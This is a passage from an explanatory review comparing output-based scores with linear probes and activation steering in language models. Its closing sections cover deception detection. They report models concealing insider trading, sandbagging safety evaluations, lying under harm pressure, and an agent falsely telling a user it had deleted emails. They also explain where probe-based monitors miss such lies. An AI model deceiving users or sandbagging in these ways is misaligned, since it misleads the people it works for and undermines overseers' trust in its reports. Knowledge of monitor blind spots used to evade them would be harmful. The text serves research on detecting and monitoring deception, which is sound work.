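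Villuri and colleagues raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0% by changing only the threshold, from 0 to a value τ chosen on 29 structures and tested on the thirtieth. The best τ was 2.93 and hardly varied from one set of structures to the next. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required no labelled examples, but it relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid. Someone monitoring a deployed model would rarely know what proportion were valid.

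The repair stops at 81% because the two groups of margins overlap more than in the toy example. Their averages are 1.72 standard deviations apart, measured by the spread within each group. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements of this kind, calls this distance d′. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2) and best accuracy = Φ(d′/2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A d′ of 1.72 gives an AUROC of 0.888 and an accuracy of 80.5%, very close to the measured 0.887 and 81.0%. Along the probe's direction the averages were 2.28 standard deviations apart, so some of the information does not reach the margin. But the threshold did far more damage than that loss.

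Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the new threshold. On the 1,120 questions whose structures did not appear in the examples, the average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.9%. The AUROC of the margin barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples reordered the questions somewhat (the rank correlation between the margins before and after was 0.79), so they did more than subtract a constant, but the reordering helped little. Letting the model write out its reasoning first raised accuracy to 90.2%, which no threshold on the original margins could have achieved. The extra tokens presumably let the model compute something new.

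In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 favoured answers that came near the end of the prompt or were common in its training data. They estimated this bias by giving the model an empty input such as "N/A", then adjusted its probabilities so that every answer was equally likely for that input. This raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Burns and colleagues later used a similar adjustment, which halved the gap between CCS and the models' answers.

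The empty-input method failed on the logic task, bringing accuracy to only 55.9%. Changing the placeholder moved the estimated offset by two standard deviations, so the offset evidently depends on real content in the prompt. We also can't assume that a model leans towards YES. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a tendency to answer "no" regardless of what that answer implied, and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased towards yes and others towards no. Researchers therefore have to estimate the threshold separately for each model and prompt.

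Villuri and colleagues then varied the phrasing, the answer labels and the order of the options for five models from three families. In the 90 versions whose labels were meaningful words, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (a rank correlation of −0.93) and was no better than chance beyond about two standard deviations. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since any score performs badly if the threshold lies far outside the data. More informatively, rewording the prompt changed the ranking much less than it changed the answers. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts fell from 10.7 points to 2.2 once each prompt had its own threshold.

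The last stage of training does not seem to cause the offset, because the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, which had not been through that stage, already had one of 2.6 standard deviations. The base 4B model had almost none, so on this task the offset looks more like a weakness of very small models that the prompt can make better or worse.

### What is left for the probe in larger models

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
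|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy under forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage in AUROC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The probe's lead almost disappears as models grow from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals for the two larger models are barely above zero. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output.

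However, the probe's lead over the margin shrinks partly because of a ceiling effect. At 4B, the margin misorders only 2.1% of the pairs of valid and invalid conclusions. The probe misorders 1.1%, a reduction of about half, compared with about two-thirds at 0.6B. Relative to the margin's error rate, the probe's advantage has therefore shrunk much less than the last row suggests.

The 4B model got 82 of the 1,200 questions wrong in free text, and the probe was right on 52 of those (63.4%). The probe was right on 95.0% of all questions, so it must have been wrong on about 30 that the model got right. The two therefore disagreed on roughly 7% of questions, although the probe's accuracy was only 1.8 points higher.

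The fall in free-text accuracy at 8B comes mainly from the 113 replies that contained neither YES nor NO. On the other 1,087, the model was right 93.7% of the time. Making the model choose one of the two words, with the original threshold, raised accuracy from 84.8% to 94.3%. This accounts for the whole rise to 94.2% that Villuri and colleagues credit to the fitted threshold. The case for a one-number repair therefore rests mainly on the results for the smallest models.

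### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure in models whose answers are no better than chance. The margin and the probe together indicate which kind has occurred.

| Failure | Margin | Probe | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | A new threshold, or a prompt that moves the margins |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Access to the activations |
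| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing that a linear probe can find |

"Concealed" here describes where the information is and doesn't imply an intention to hide it. The categories are matters of degree. On the logic task, Qwen3-0.6B is mainly miscalibrated, but the probe also beats the margin by 0.076, which is a small amount of concealment. "Absent" is the least certain category, because a linear probe can miss information.

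A comparison of this kind would be worthless if it found a gap in every task, so the researchers built the maze task described earlier, in which an ant moves on a grid and the model might have nothing to find. Each wrong position is the right answer to another question with the same number of moves. The position alone therefore doesn't indicate whether an answer is right, and a probe given only the position had an AUROC of exactly 0.500.

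Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin and the probe were both close to chance, and the verdict is "absent". On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The margin is therefore 0.087 above chance and the probe 0.204, so the margin misses more than half of what the probe recovers. Villuri and colleagues treat this as a smaller version of the logic result, but by their own criteria it is closer to concealment than to miscalibration. The 1.7B model fits their account better. Its margin had an AUROC of 0.799 on the maze, and a new threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

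The margin failed in another way when the answers were arbitrary letters. In one version of the logic task, the model had to answer B if the conclusion followed and A if it did not. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every pair backwards. Moving the threshold left accuracy at about 50%, because it cannot correct a reversed ranking. Swapping the letters would raise the AUROC to 0.97. The information is still in the output, but it takes a few labelled examples to discover that the letters are reversed.

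Reversed rankings also occur with ordinary labels. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open-weight models and their base versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers often ranked the human texts as more likely to be AI-written. Laubrock argues that the threshold account cannot explain this, because a bias towards "human" shifts the evidence equally for every text and so cannot reverse the ranking.

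Pilot results in the same paper suggest that both kinds of failure also affect commercial models. Four such models each labelled at most 16% of AI-written chat messages as AI. The models also rated their confidence, which gives a graded score without access to activations. Claude Opus 4.6's score separated human from AI messages with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt. A model that ranks the messages this well but rarely answers "AI" has a misplaced threshold. GPT-5.4-mini's AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.34, which is worse than chance and can't be explained by a misplaced threshold.

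### When the answer's wording gives it away

In the logic and maze tasks, the model's only visible behaviour is one word. In much of the research on hidden knowledge, the model instead writes an answer, and a probe is trained to predict whether that answer is right. The text then contains many clues that can be found without looking at the activations.

Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions, then tested how well probes and a classifier could predict which ones were correct, as judged by two other language models. The classifier used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, its format and whether it was complete. For the 4B model, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.947 under a strict definition of correctness and 0.970 under a lenient one, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the probe. Combining the two did not improve the score. The visible features worked well because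 these models mostly failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, which is easy to detect from the text.

The labelling method also affected the comparison. When the researchers marked an answer as correct because it shared enough keywords with the expected one, the probe seemed much more competitive, scoring 0.856 against 0.870 for the visible features. But keyword labels partly measure wording, which activations encode, so a probe can predict the labels without detecting correctness. Testing on new logical structures does not reveal this problem, because the relation between wording and label carries over to them. Using the two judges' labels instead reduced the share of answers marked strictly correct from 15.7% to 5.5%.

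Other studies have found similar shortcuts. According to *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), the length of a response often detects false answers as well as more sophisticated methods, because false answers tend to be longer. The question alone can also predict whether the model will answer correctly. Villuri and colleagues found that four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises, predicted success better than any probe that read the model before it began to answer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the share of correct answers ranged from 62.2% in one category of question to 19.5% in another. Predictors based on the prompt alone came within 2.4 points of the probe's accuracy, a difference smaller than the variation between test sets.

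Question difficulty cannot explain every result from written answers. Orgad and colleagues' probe chose among 30 answers to the same question, so difficulty was constant. Differences in the answers' length and format might still have helped the probe.

A fairer test gives the output side everything available and then asks what the activations add. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, did this for two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on cybersecurity questions. Their baseline combined the chosen answer, its form, its text, the prompt, and a set of confidence signals such as token scores and agreement between repeated samples. They then added one score from a probe and measured the rise in AUROC:

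Δ = AUROC(output + activations) − AUROC(output).

On multiple-choice questions, Δ was 0.029 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama figure fell to 0.039 when the baseline included the full response as well as the chosen option. When the models had to recall catalogue identifiers for attack techniques and software weaknesses, Δ was only 0.002 and 0.004.

The recall figures are weak evidence about activations, because the task left almost no room for improvement. Li and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it contained an identifier that does not exist, and the same identifiers could appear in both the training and test data. Predicting errors from the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. The multiple-choice result is better evidence, and there the activations gave a modest but real improvement.

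### Does the threshold account extend to factual questions?

The logic and maze tasks are synthetic and all in English, and their prompts contain everything the model needs. Factual questions require the model to retrieve something from memory, which could fail in other ways. Gekhman and colleagues found a large gap on such questions even after taking token probabilities into account. A misplaced threshold cannot have produced that gap, because their measure K compares only answers to the same question, so adding a constant to every answer's score does not change it. The gap that Cho and colleagues found on TruthfulQA also cannot be affected by any single threshold, because it is a difference in AUROC.

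A more natural task also provides evidence against the threshold account. The probes in *Grounding Probes* (2026) read the activations of an "observer" model while it reads another model's response, and predict whether the response contains unsupported claims. On texts written from structured data, the probes had AUROCs between 0.861 and 0.880. The researchers also asked the observers directly. One with 3 billion parameters almost never answered Yes, which looks like the logic result with the bias reversed. But its score had an AUROC of 0.421 on the same kind of text, below the chance level of 0.5, so a better threshold would not have fixed the problem.

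These results rule out a constant bias as the explanation, but the output may still have contained the information. An output score can rank answers badly because the prompt elicits the judgement badly. Gekhman and colleagues' best output score, P(True), was the probability of the letter A, where A stood for "correct" and B for "incorrect". Villuri and colleagues found that using letters as labels could reverse a model's margin even when words worked well. P(True) cannot have been reversed in general, since it beat the other output scores, but using words or adding a few worked examples might have improved it.

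The studies also chose their wrong answers differently. Gekhman and colleagues drew theirs from the model's own attempts, so many were answers it was likely to give, which makes the test harder for any score based on output probabilities. Villuri and colleagues wrote their invalid conclusions independently of what the model tended to produce. In both studies, the probe had the advantage of labelled data. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 labelled questions, whereas P(True) used none. The margin did well on the logic task without labelled data, but on factual questions a trained score based on the output might do considerably better than an untrained one.

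An experiment to decide between the two accounts could reuse Gekhman and colleagues' questions and candidate answers. It would show the model each candidate and ask whether it is correct, with the response options given as words and as letters, in both orders, with and without worked examples. The probe could use activations from the same prompts, since Gekhman and colleagues found in early trials that it worked about as well on such prompts as on the plain question and answer. A small classifier, trained on the same 2,000 labelled questions as the probe, would combine the output scores. Adding the probe's score to that classifier would show how much K rises, as Li and colleagues did with AUROC. If K hardly rises, the reported gap came mostly from reading the output poorly. If most of the gap remains, the activations contain knowledge missing from these output scores. Repeating the test on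 larger models would then show whether the gap shrinks with size, as it did on the logic task.

Activations alone could not show whether a model chose wrongly because of a bias towards one option or because its output failed to use the relevant information. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trains one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option that the model will choose. The second probe is often more than 90% accurate, but we would expect that in either case.

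The experiment would also have to specify which logits to include in the output score. A model's vocabulary usually has far more tokens than an activation vector has numbers, so the full list of logits is generally enough to reconstruct the final activation vector. A linear classifier trained on the full list could therefore match any linear probe on that vector, and the distinction between internal and output scores would disappear at the last layer. But using only the YES and NO logits may underestimate how much information the output contains.

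In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much the logits of models that answer questions about images reveal about those images. They asked each model whether an object was present, then tried to predict other facts about the image from the logits. The logits for "Yes" and "No" held mainly information that affected the answer, such as how much noise had been added to the picture. Larger sets of logits also revealed properties the question had not mentioned, such as the object's size and material. The researchers also simulated having only the top 20 logits, which many commercial services provide. Testing factual knowledge with 2 logits, 20 logits and the full activations would show whether an outside user could recover what the probe finds without access to the model itself.

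## Why does information a probe can read often fail to change the answer?

If a probe finds the right answer in a model's activations but the model still gives the wrong one, an obvious fix is to edit the activations until the output matches the probe's reading. Such edits sometimes work very well and sometimes do nothing. An edit may fail because the layers that produce the answer don't use the direction the probe found, or because it pushes in a badly chosen direction or at the wrong strength. The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with the labelled property, such as the style of a question, in which case the model may never have had the information.

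### Two large gaps

SelfAware, a dataset for testing whether models abstain when they can't answer, mixes 2,338 ordinary questions with 1,031 that have no answer, for instance because they are subjective or about the future. In a 2026 experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a linear probe told the two kinds apart with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind) of 97.4%, but the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

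The model also abstained on 27% of the answerable questions, so its abstentions were almost unrelated to whether a question had an answer. The unanswerable questions it answered lay slightly further towards the "unanswerable" end of the difference-of-means direction than those it declined. We would expect the reverse if the model used this direction to decide when to abstain.

However, the probe may not have detected answerability. The answerable questions came from existing question sets such as TriviaQA, while the dataset's creators wrote the others to be unknowable. A probe could score well by distinguishing trivia questions from speculative ones. The experiment included no steering, so it can't show whether the model had information about answerability and didn't use it, or never had it.

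Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, found a similar gap in medical triage. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 400 short patient cases, 144 of which physicians had judged to contain a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model flagged 65 of the hazards (45.1%), while a probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.982. These two measures are not comparable, although the researchers subtract one from the other to report a gap of 53 points. The probe's accuracy was about 96% and the model's about 70%, a gap of 26 points.

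Some of that gap comes from how responses were scored. A response counted as a warning only if it contained a listed phrase such as "call your doctor", but the model often addressed the care coordinator and recommended contacting the patient's provider. A refined list of phrases raised the share of hazards flagged to 72.9%, so the model had flagged about half of the 79 hazards first counted as missed.

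The probe's score is also hard to interpret. Half of the cases were written by a physician and half were real patient messages. A hazard was present in 66% of the physician's cases but only 6% of the patient messages, so a classifier that detected only the source of a case would have an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 0.83. The probe already had an AUROC of 0.96 at the first layer, where activations mostly reflect which words are present. Vocabulary and writing style may therefore account for much of what looks like clinical knowledge. Training and testing a probe on the physician's cases alone would help settle this.

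### Attempts to correct the triage errors

Basu and colleagues tried four kinds of edit. One used Steerling-8B, a model with a built-in layer of 33,732 named concepts whose values researchers can overwrite. Another raised the 20 features most associated with hazards in a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of features, most of them zero for any given input. The last two edits were nearly the same. Both took the average activation for hazards that Qwen had caught, subtracted the average for those it had missed, and added the difference while the model ran, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23.

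| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Random concepts set to zero (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Sparse features raised (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Layer 22 difference, strength 1 (Qwen) | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Layer 22 difference, strength 5 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
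| Layer 23 difference, strength 1 (Qwen) | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Random direction, strength 1 (Qwen) | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Layer 23 difference, strength 10 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

The Steerling result looks like the effect of disturbing the model at random. Switching off hazard concepts should have made the model miss more hazards, but it worked best of the settings the researchers tried for those concepts. Switching off random concepts worked at least as well.

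Basu and colleagues suggest that the sparse features had no effect because later layers compensated for the change. But random features had no effect either, and neither did doubling the strength of the edit, so the edit may have been too weak to test anything. The researchers also trained the autoencoder on only these 400 cases, and they acknowledge that a better one might isolate hazards more cleanly.

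The layer 23 results are the best evidence that crude editing was part of the problem, because the same direction achieved nothing at strength 1 and corrected 19 hazards at strength 10. At strength 5, that direction had a net gain of 10, while a random direction had a net loss of 6. The researchers did not complete a random control at strength 10.

Even the gain of 15 may overstate the improvement in triage. The counts cover only hazards, so an edit that made Qwen recommend urgent care for everyone would also score well. The direction also came from the same hazards it was tested on. And because the marking had missed many real warnings, the "caught" and "missed" cases differed partly in wording, so steering towards phrases such as "call your doctor" would count as correcting an error.

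### Steering that works

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, the best-known early success, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) edited LLaMA-7B's attention heads, the components in each layer that move information between token positions. They trained a separate probe on each head to tell true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and the best was 83.3% accurate. They report a 40-point gap between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers, but the probe only had to classify answers supplied to it, which is easier than generating its own.

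The method selects the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 of them in the main setting. While the model writes, it replaces each selected head's output a with

a + ασθ,

where θ points from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along θ, and α sets the strength.

The main score multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative, so a model can't do well by always declining to comment. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, the score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%. For Vicuna, another such version, it rose from 51.5% to 74.0%, but the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

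Steering raised Alpaca's accuracy only from 27.8% to 31.9% when the model had to rank given answers instead of writing its own. It therefore changed what the model wrote much more than how it ranked answers, and some of the improvement may come from caution rather than better use of facts. With the same small share of the questions to learn from, steering raised the original LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 43.5%, while worked examples in the prompt raised it to 49.5%.

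When Li and colleagues also compared steering directions, each at its best strength, LLaMA-7B scored 42.3% when steered along the difference of means, 34.8% along the probe's own weights and 31.2% along a random direction. The weights that classify best are often poor for steering, as Marks and Tegmark also found, so a failed edit along them is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

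A later method, KAPPA (unrelated to Cohen's kappa), adjusts each activation individually. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* builds it from the two probes described earlier, one for the right option and one for the model's choice. Suppose the "knowledge" probe scores two options 1 and 3, while the "prediction" probe scores them 4 and 2. KAPPA makes the smallest change to the activation that turns the prediction scores into 1 and 3:

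h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(k − p),

where W holds the prediction probe's weights, k is the list of knowledge scores and p is the list of prediction scores. The full method can also amplify k.

On TruthfulQA with four options, KAPPA raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the knowledge probe's 76.3%. Difference-of-means steering, a cruder edit, reached only 62.3%, which left most of the gap. KAPPA improved Qwen2.5-7B from 58.8% to 64.1%, closing about a quarter of the gap to its probe's 80.1%.

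The geometry of the probes may explain why copying the scores across is necessary. In the late layers, the two probes' weights are almost at right angles, about as far apart as random sets of directions, so moving an activation along the knowledge directions would barely change the scores that predict the model's choice. This supports the view that the output does not use the probed directions.

But KAPPA's success doesn't prove that the model had the knowledge. The method writes a trained probe's answer into the part of the activation that predicts the model's choice, so it would also raise accuracy if the probe had learned a pattern in the labels. On BBQ, a test of social bias, "undetermined" is the right answer to about half of the questions. Llama chose it 13–27% of the time, and the probes chose it 38–51% of the time. A probe could reach that rate partly by learning how often the option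 is right. Many probes transferred poorly between datasets, as we would expect if they had learned such patterns. When Qwen had to write its own answers to TruthfulQA, KAPPA raised accuracy only from 41.7% to 44.2%.

### Does the output use the probed direction?

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about invented entities, with questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly separated these questions from ones about real entities, but the model still made up an answer about 70% of the time. When the researchers steered the model with the difference-of-means direction between the two kinds of question, it refused less often.

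They compared that direction with a refusal direction, which was the average of the output weights for words such as "cannot" minus the average for words such as "Yes". The cosine between the two was −0.06, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A second detection direction, built from the output weights for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately", had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction.

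The most direct test removed the detection component from the activation at the last layer. The model still began its answer by copying "Nor" from "Norlandia", and the probability of doing so barely changed from about 99%. The final step evidently did not use that component. But earlier layers may have used it, and other directions also separate real from invented entities. The two detection directions were almost at right angles, so removing one could leave the other intact.

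Crude steering is a less likely explanation here, because steering could control other behaviour in the same model. A direction built from the output weights for two opening symbols switched the format of its JSON answers every time, while none of 100 random directions did. Llama 3.2 1B had a similar cosine between detection and refusal, 0.20, but refused every invented entity. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle between the two can't predict whether steering will work.

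They also rotated the detection direction built from output weights by 15° towards refusal. Steering with the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% on 30 obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% on 30 plausible ones, with one false refusal among 55 real questions. The baseline was no steering, so these results show that steering helped, but not that the rotation did. In an earlier trial on 20 invented entities, the model refused 85% of the time with the unrotated direction and 90% with the rotated one, a difference of one question.

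A probe's direction may also combine information that the model uses with information that it does not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to write each activation as a sum of features, h ≈ Σ f_i d_i, where d_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is how strongly it is active. Leaving out the constant, a probe's sum then splits into one contribution per feature:

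w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i).

The researchers ranked the features by the size of w·d_i, which measures how closely each aligns with the probe, and then by how sensitive the True–False margin was to each one. The top 100 in the two lists shared only 12 features, although chance would give fewer than one. The researchers then removed chosen features from the activations and counted how many answers flipped.

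| Removed from the activations | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18% |
| 16 features with the largest contributions to the probe | 18% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6–7% |
| 16 random features | 1% |

Removing the 16 most aligned features moved the probe's reading about three times as far as removing the 16 shared ones, but flipped only half as many answers. The difference was smaller on statements held back from the ranking, where removing features aligned only with the probe flipped 8.5% of answers, compared with 12.2% for shared features.

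The second row of the table complicates the claim in the paper's title. Tiwari and colleagues chose the features in that row by combining alignment with activation, since a rarely active feature contributes little however well it aligns. Removing them changed both the probe's reading and the model's answers more than removing any other set of 16. The features that contribute most to the probe therefore do affect behaviour, but it is a mistake to identify them from the weights alone.

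An edit can flip a model's answers without making them more accurate. In one test of 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from True to False and 4 the other way, while factual accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The researchers take the consistent direction as evidence that the features are causal, but the model had answered True to 710 of the 800 statements, so there were few False answers to flip. The edit changed about 12% of the True answers and 4% of the False ones. A strong tendency to answer True can also hide an edit's effect, as with the misplaced thresholds described earlier.

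### Control without detection

Sometimes the mismatch is reversed, and steering works although a probe finds almost nothing. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared two settings in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one, the prompt told the model to deceive. In the other, the prompt only described a situation with an incentive to deceive, so any deception was "spontaneous". Another language model judged the responses to the spontaneous prompts and gave steered responses scores from 0 to 100 for fabrication and omission.

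A probe detected spontaneous deception with a balanced accuracy of 93.4% on the response tokens but only 53.0%, close to chance, on the last prompt token. Yet the best steering directions came from that last prompt token. Adding the omission direction raised the average omission score on spontaneous prompts from 49.7 to 87.8, and subtracting it lowered the score to 14.0.

One possible reason is that averaging over many prompts reveals a small shift that is hidden in any single case by the variation between prompts. The response tokens also contain the deceptive text, which makes deception easier to detect but does not necessarily show what led the model to write it. If it doesn't, a steering direction built at the position where the probe is most accurate could fail to change the model's behaviour, even when that behaviour is otherwise easy to change.

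Detection and steering also transferred differently between the two settings. Probes trained on spontaneous deception were 98.0% accurate on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception were at best 89.3% accurate on spontaneous deception. But steering directions from instructed deception usually transferred better. They raised fabrication on spontaneous prompts from 6.2 to 84.8, whereas directions from spontaneous deception raised it on honest instructed prompts from 0 to only 22.4. For omission, the two kinds of direction induced deception in the other setting about equally well.

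Luikham also tested whether steering could stop spontaneous fabrication. Among the few scenarios in which the model had fabricated, subtracting the instructed direction brought the score below 50 in 97% of cases, and subtracting the spontaneous one did so in 86%. Subtracting random directions did so in 35% on average, so a success rate of a third would not have been evidence that a direction controlled deception.

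## Do probes detect lies that models are told or pressed to tell?

Luikham's probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the other way round, so the way a lie arises can affect whether a probe detects it. Most research on lie detection uses prompted lies because researchers can produce them on demand. They usually ask a question neutrally and treat the model's consistent answer as its belief. They then ask again with an instruction or an incentive to say something else, and label the response a lie if it contradicts that belief. The label is a behavioural measure, since researchers infer the belief from the model's answers rather than its activations.

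### Training on instructions to deceive

Much of the optimism about probes as lie detectors comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using pairs of identical statements, one following an instruction to be honest and the other an instruction to deceive, so the statement's wording can't separate the two classes. But the examples were labelled by instruction, so the probe could learn to detect an instruction to deceive rather than a false statement.

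The researchers then tested the probes in situations unlike the training data. In one, the model concealed insider trading. In another, it "sandbagged", or deliberately did badly, on a safety evaluation. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they compared logistic regression, difference of means and features from a sparse autoencoder. Logistic regression was best at separating deceptive replies from unrelated conversations, but the methods were about equally good at separating deceptive replies from honest ones.

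The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe was reported to catch at least 96% of deceptive replies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the published code that sets the threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of deceptive replies caught to 73.2%. The AUROCs didn't change, because they don't depend on a threshold.

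False alarms are harder to assess. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) cites the Apollo work as a case in which a probe responded to deception-related scenarios whether or not the reply was deceptive. A threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat could therefore flag far more of the honest replies a model gives when it has an incentive to lie, and a monitor would need to leave those replies unflagged. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

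### A high AUROC with many misses

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Its 477 tasks take place in simulated email, shopping, payment and similar apps. Each task puts the agent under pressure, such as a notice from an authority, a threat to its future use or a tool that fails, but the agent can always report honestly what happened. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota without deleting anything, then told the user it had deleted all the eligible email threads.

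Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged whether each agent's report contradicted the record of what it had seen and done. Among the nine models tested, the share of runs judged deceptive ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers then trained probes to detect three kinds of deception. The probe for falsification, or explicit false claims, had an AUROC of 0.979 on 332 Gemini runs, 37 of which contained a falsification.

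They set the probe's thresholds by the share of neutral turns it would flag. Runs averaged 16 turns, so these rates do not show how many runs without a falsification the probe would flag, but the AUROC limits that number. The 37 runs with a falsification and the 295 without form 10,915 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.979 means that the probe ranks roughly 230 of these pairs in the wrong order. At the strictest threshold, the probe missed 30 runs with a falsification. Each run it flagged wrongly must have scored higher than all 30, adding at least 30 wrongly ordered pairs, so it flagged at most seven runs without a falsification.

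| Neutral turns flagged | Falsifications caught | Falsifications missed | Other runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 30 | at most 7 of 295 |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 16 | at most 14 of 295 |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 0 | no useful limit |

At the 1% threshold, the probe and the judge disagree on 30 to 37 runs, which is little better than a monitor that never flags anything, since that would disagree with the judge on 37. The 2% threshold works better, but choosing it well requires labelled examples of the deception, which someone monitoring a new model may not have. When Zhang and colleagues combined the probes for all three kinds of deception, the AUROC was 0.943 and the share caught at the 2% threshold fell to 35.9%.

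These figures also don't describe Gemini's own activations, which are not public. The researchers instead had an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, process the finished transcripts, and they probed its activations. GLM's input included the failed tool calls as well as Gemini's false report about them. Because the probe and the judge both relied on the same transcript, their agreement doesn't show whether anything in Gemini's activations marked the report as false.

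### Lies that nobody asked for

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench to test detectors on a wider range of lies. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models, in seven datasets, two of which use models fine-tuned to lie. Each lie is about either the outside world or the model itself and what it knows or has done. The lies also differ in the reason for lying. The prompt encourages some of them, while for others the reason is "inherent", meaning that the model lies without such encouragement.

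The five prompted settings are as follows:

- In instructed deception, the model says whether a statement is true, sometimes under an instruction to deceive.
- In the convincing game, it tries to persuade a user of something false about itself, for example that it is human.
- In insider trading, it conceals what it did.
- In harm-pressure choice, a user with a harmful purpose asks a multiple-choice question, and the model picks a different answer from its usual one.
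- In harm-pressure knowledge report, the model says that it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question, although it does.

The next table gives the AUROCs that Al Zami and colleagues reported for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes in the last two columns were both trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. The first is the benchmark's own probe at layer 20, and the second uses the same method at layer 40, the middle of the model.

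| Setting | Lie is about | Reason | Lies / responses | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Itself | Encouraged | 167 / 267 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructed deception | World | Encouraged | 3,045 / 5,432 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | Itself | Encouraged | 423 / 1,080 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Harm-pressure choice | World | Inherent | 134 / 2,134 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Itself | Inherent | 139 / 2,139 | 0.12 | 0.94 |

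At layer 20, the reason for lying affects the probe's performance much more than the subject of the lie does. The probe does well on all three kinds of encouraged lie and worse than chance on both inherent kinds. Two results reverse at layer 40, where the probe separates false denials of knowledge from honest replies well but ranks honest replies about insider trading above the lies. A researcher with labels could pick the better layer for each setting, but someone monitoring a model would have to choose one in advance without knowing which kind of lie to expect.

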